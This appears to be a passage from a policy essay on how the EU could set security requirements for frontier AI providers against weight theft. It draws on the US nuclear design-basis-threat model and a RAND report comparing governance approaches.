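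In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the design basis threat for nuclear power stations. The public version includes well-trained armed groups, insiders, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Operators also receive secret details, such as how many attackers to expect. A mock attack force tests each site's guards at least once every three years. The NRC made the threat more demanding after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

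The operator's duty also has an upper limit. Under a rule from 1967, an American operator does not have to design its plant to withstand an attack by "an enemy of the United States". The rule followed a dispute over a planned power station in Florida, which opponents argued should be able to survive an attack from Cuba. The regulator considered defence against foreign enemies a job for the armed forces.

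If AI were regulated this way, a public authority would decide which attackers a company must protect against, and the company would choose the measures. Companies would have to stop criminals and insiders, and perhaps routine state operations, while governments would take responsibility for more serious threats. That would answer the complaint that fining a company for failing to stop an intelligence service punishes the victim.

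But the 1967 rule covers acts of war, which are rare and usually obvious, whereas states steal data constantly and secretly in peacetime. An army can defend a reactor once an attack begins, but a government may not learn that weights were stolen until months later, when the theft can no longer be undone. So a state that takes responsibility for the worst attackers has to help the company in advance, with warnings, staff vetting and equipment. Capping the company's duty without that help would leave the weights exposed.

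The EU would also struggle to follow the NRC in keeping part of the threat description secret. In 2005, airport staff in Vienna stopped a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, from flying with tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The EU had listed the forbidden items in an unpublished annex. The Court ruled in 2009 (C-345/06) that the annex could not impose duties on individuals. However, the Commission could publish a general description of the attackers and add confidential details in a decision sent to one provider.

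### What RAND learned from American regimes, and what the EU lacks

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also draws on interviews with specialists from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Four elements mattered most: a capable institution in charge, clear security requirements, checks on compliance, and ways to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more security gaps remained.

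By this measure, the EU's system is uneven. Its enforcement powers are strong, and the AI Office has ways to check compliance, though few staff to do so. The security requirements are the weak part because "adequate" remains undefined. The American experience suggests that large fines don't make up for vague requirements, which is a good argument for naming at least a class of attacker.

Mitch and colleagues then compared four ways to govern AI security in the United States:

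| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Only the first approach includes explicit goals for protection against states. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements. They recommend basing the choice on how dangerous one thinks AI could become. Under their principle of proportionality, requirements depend on a company's risk and its capacity to meet them. This is probably more lenient towards small companies than Article 55.

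Much of the first approach depends on one government having many powers. The United States can pass a law on AI security, collect intelligence on the attackers, vet staff and send its own experts to test a company's defences. In the EU, the Commission enforces the AI Act, but the EU Treaty leaves national security to the member states. They also don't have to share information if they think disclosure would harm their essential security interests. The AI Office could ask the French and German agencies which companies a foreign state is targeting, but it couldn't make them answer.

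Most of the leading providers are American, which makes this harder. A European agency would need the company's permission to simulate a state attack on a data centre in Texas and, in practice, probably also that of the US government, which might not want foreign officials to learn how to break into the country's most valuable AI systems. Washington can also quickly cut off access to the models, and Cornelißen cites the American blocks on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example.

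Government purchasing is also a weaker tool in Europe. The second American approach works because a company that wants federal contracts has to accept federal conditions. The AI Office doesn't control what national ministries and hospitals buy, but it could encourage them to require a certain security level. A few large countries acting together might have some influence.

These limits matter much less for protection against criminals and insiders. The AI Office can assess those threats from public evidence, hire commercial testers to imitate them, and apply the same requirement to an American and a French company. Choosing a level of protection against states is harder for the AI Office alone. National agencies would have to supply at least a rough assessment of which states are likely to attack and how, and the governments that host the data centres would have to provide help that the companies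 can't buy.
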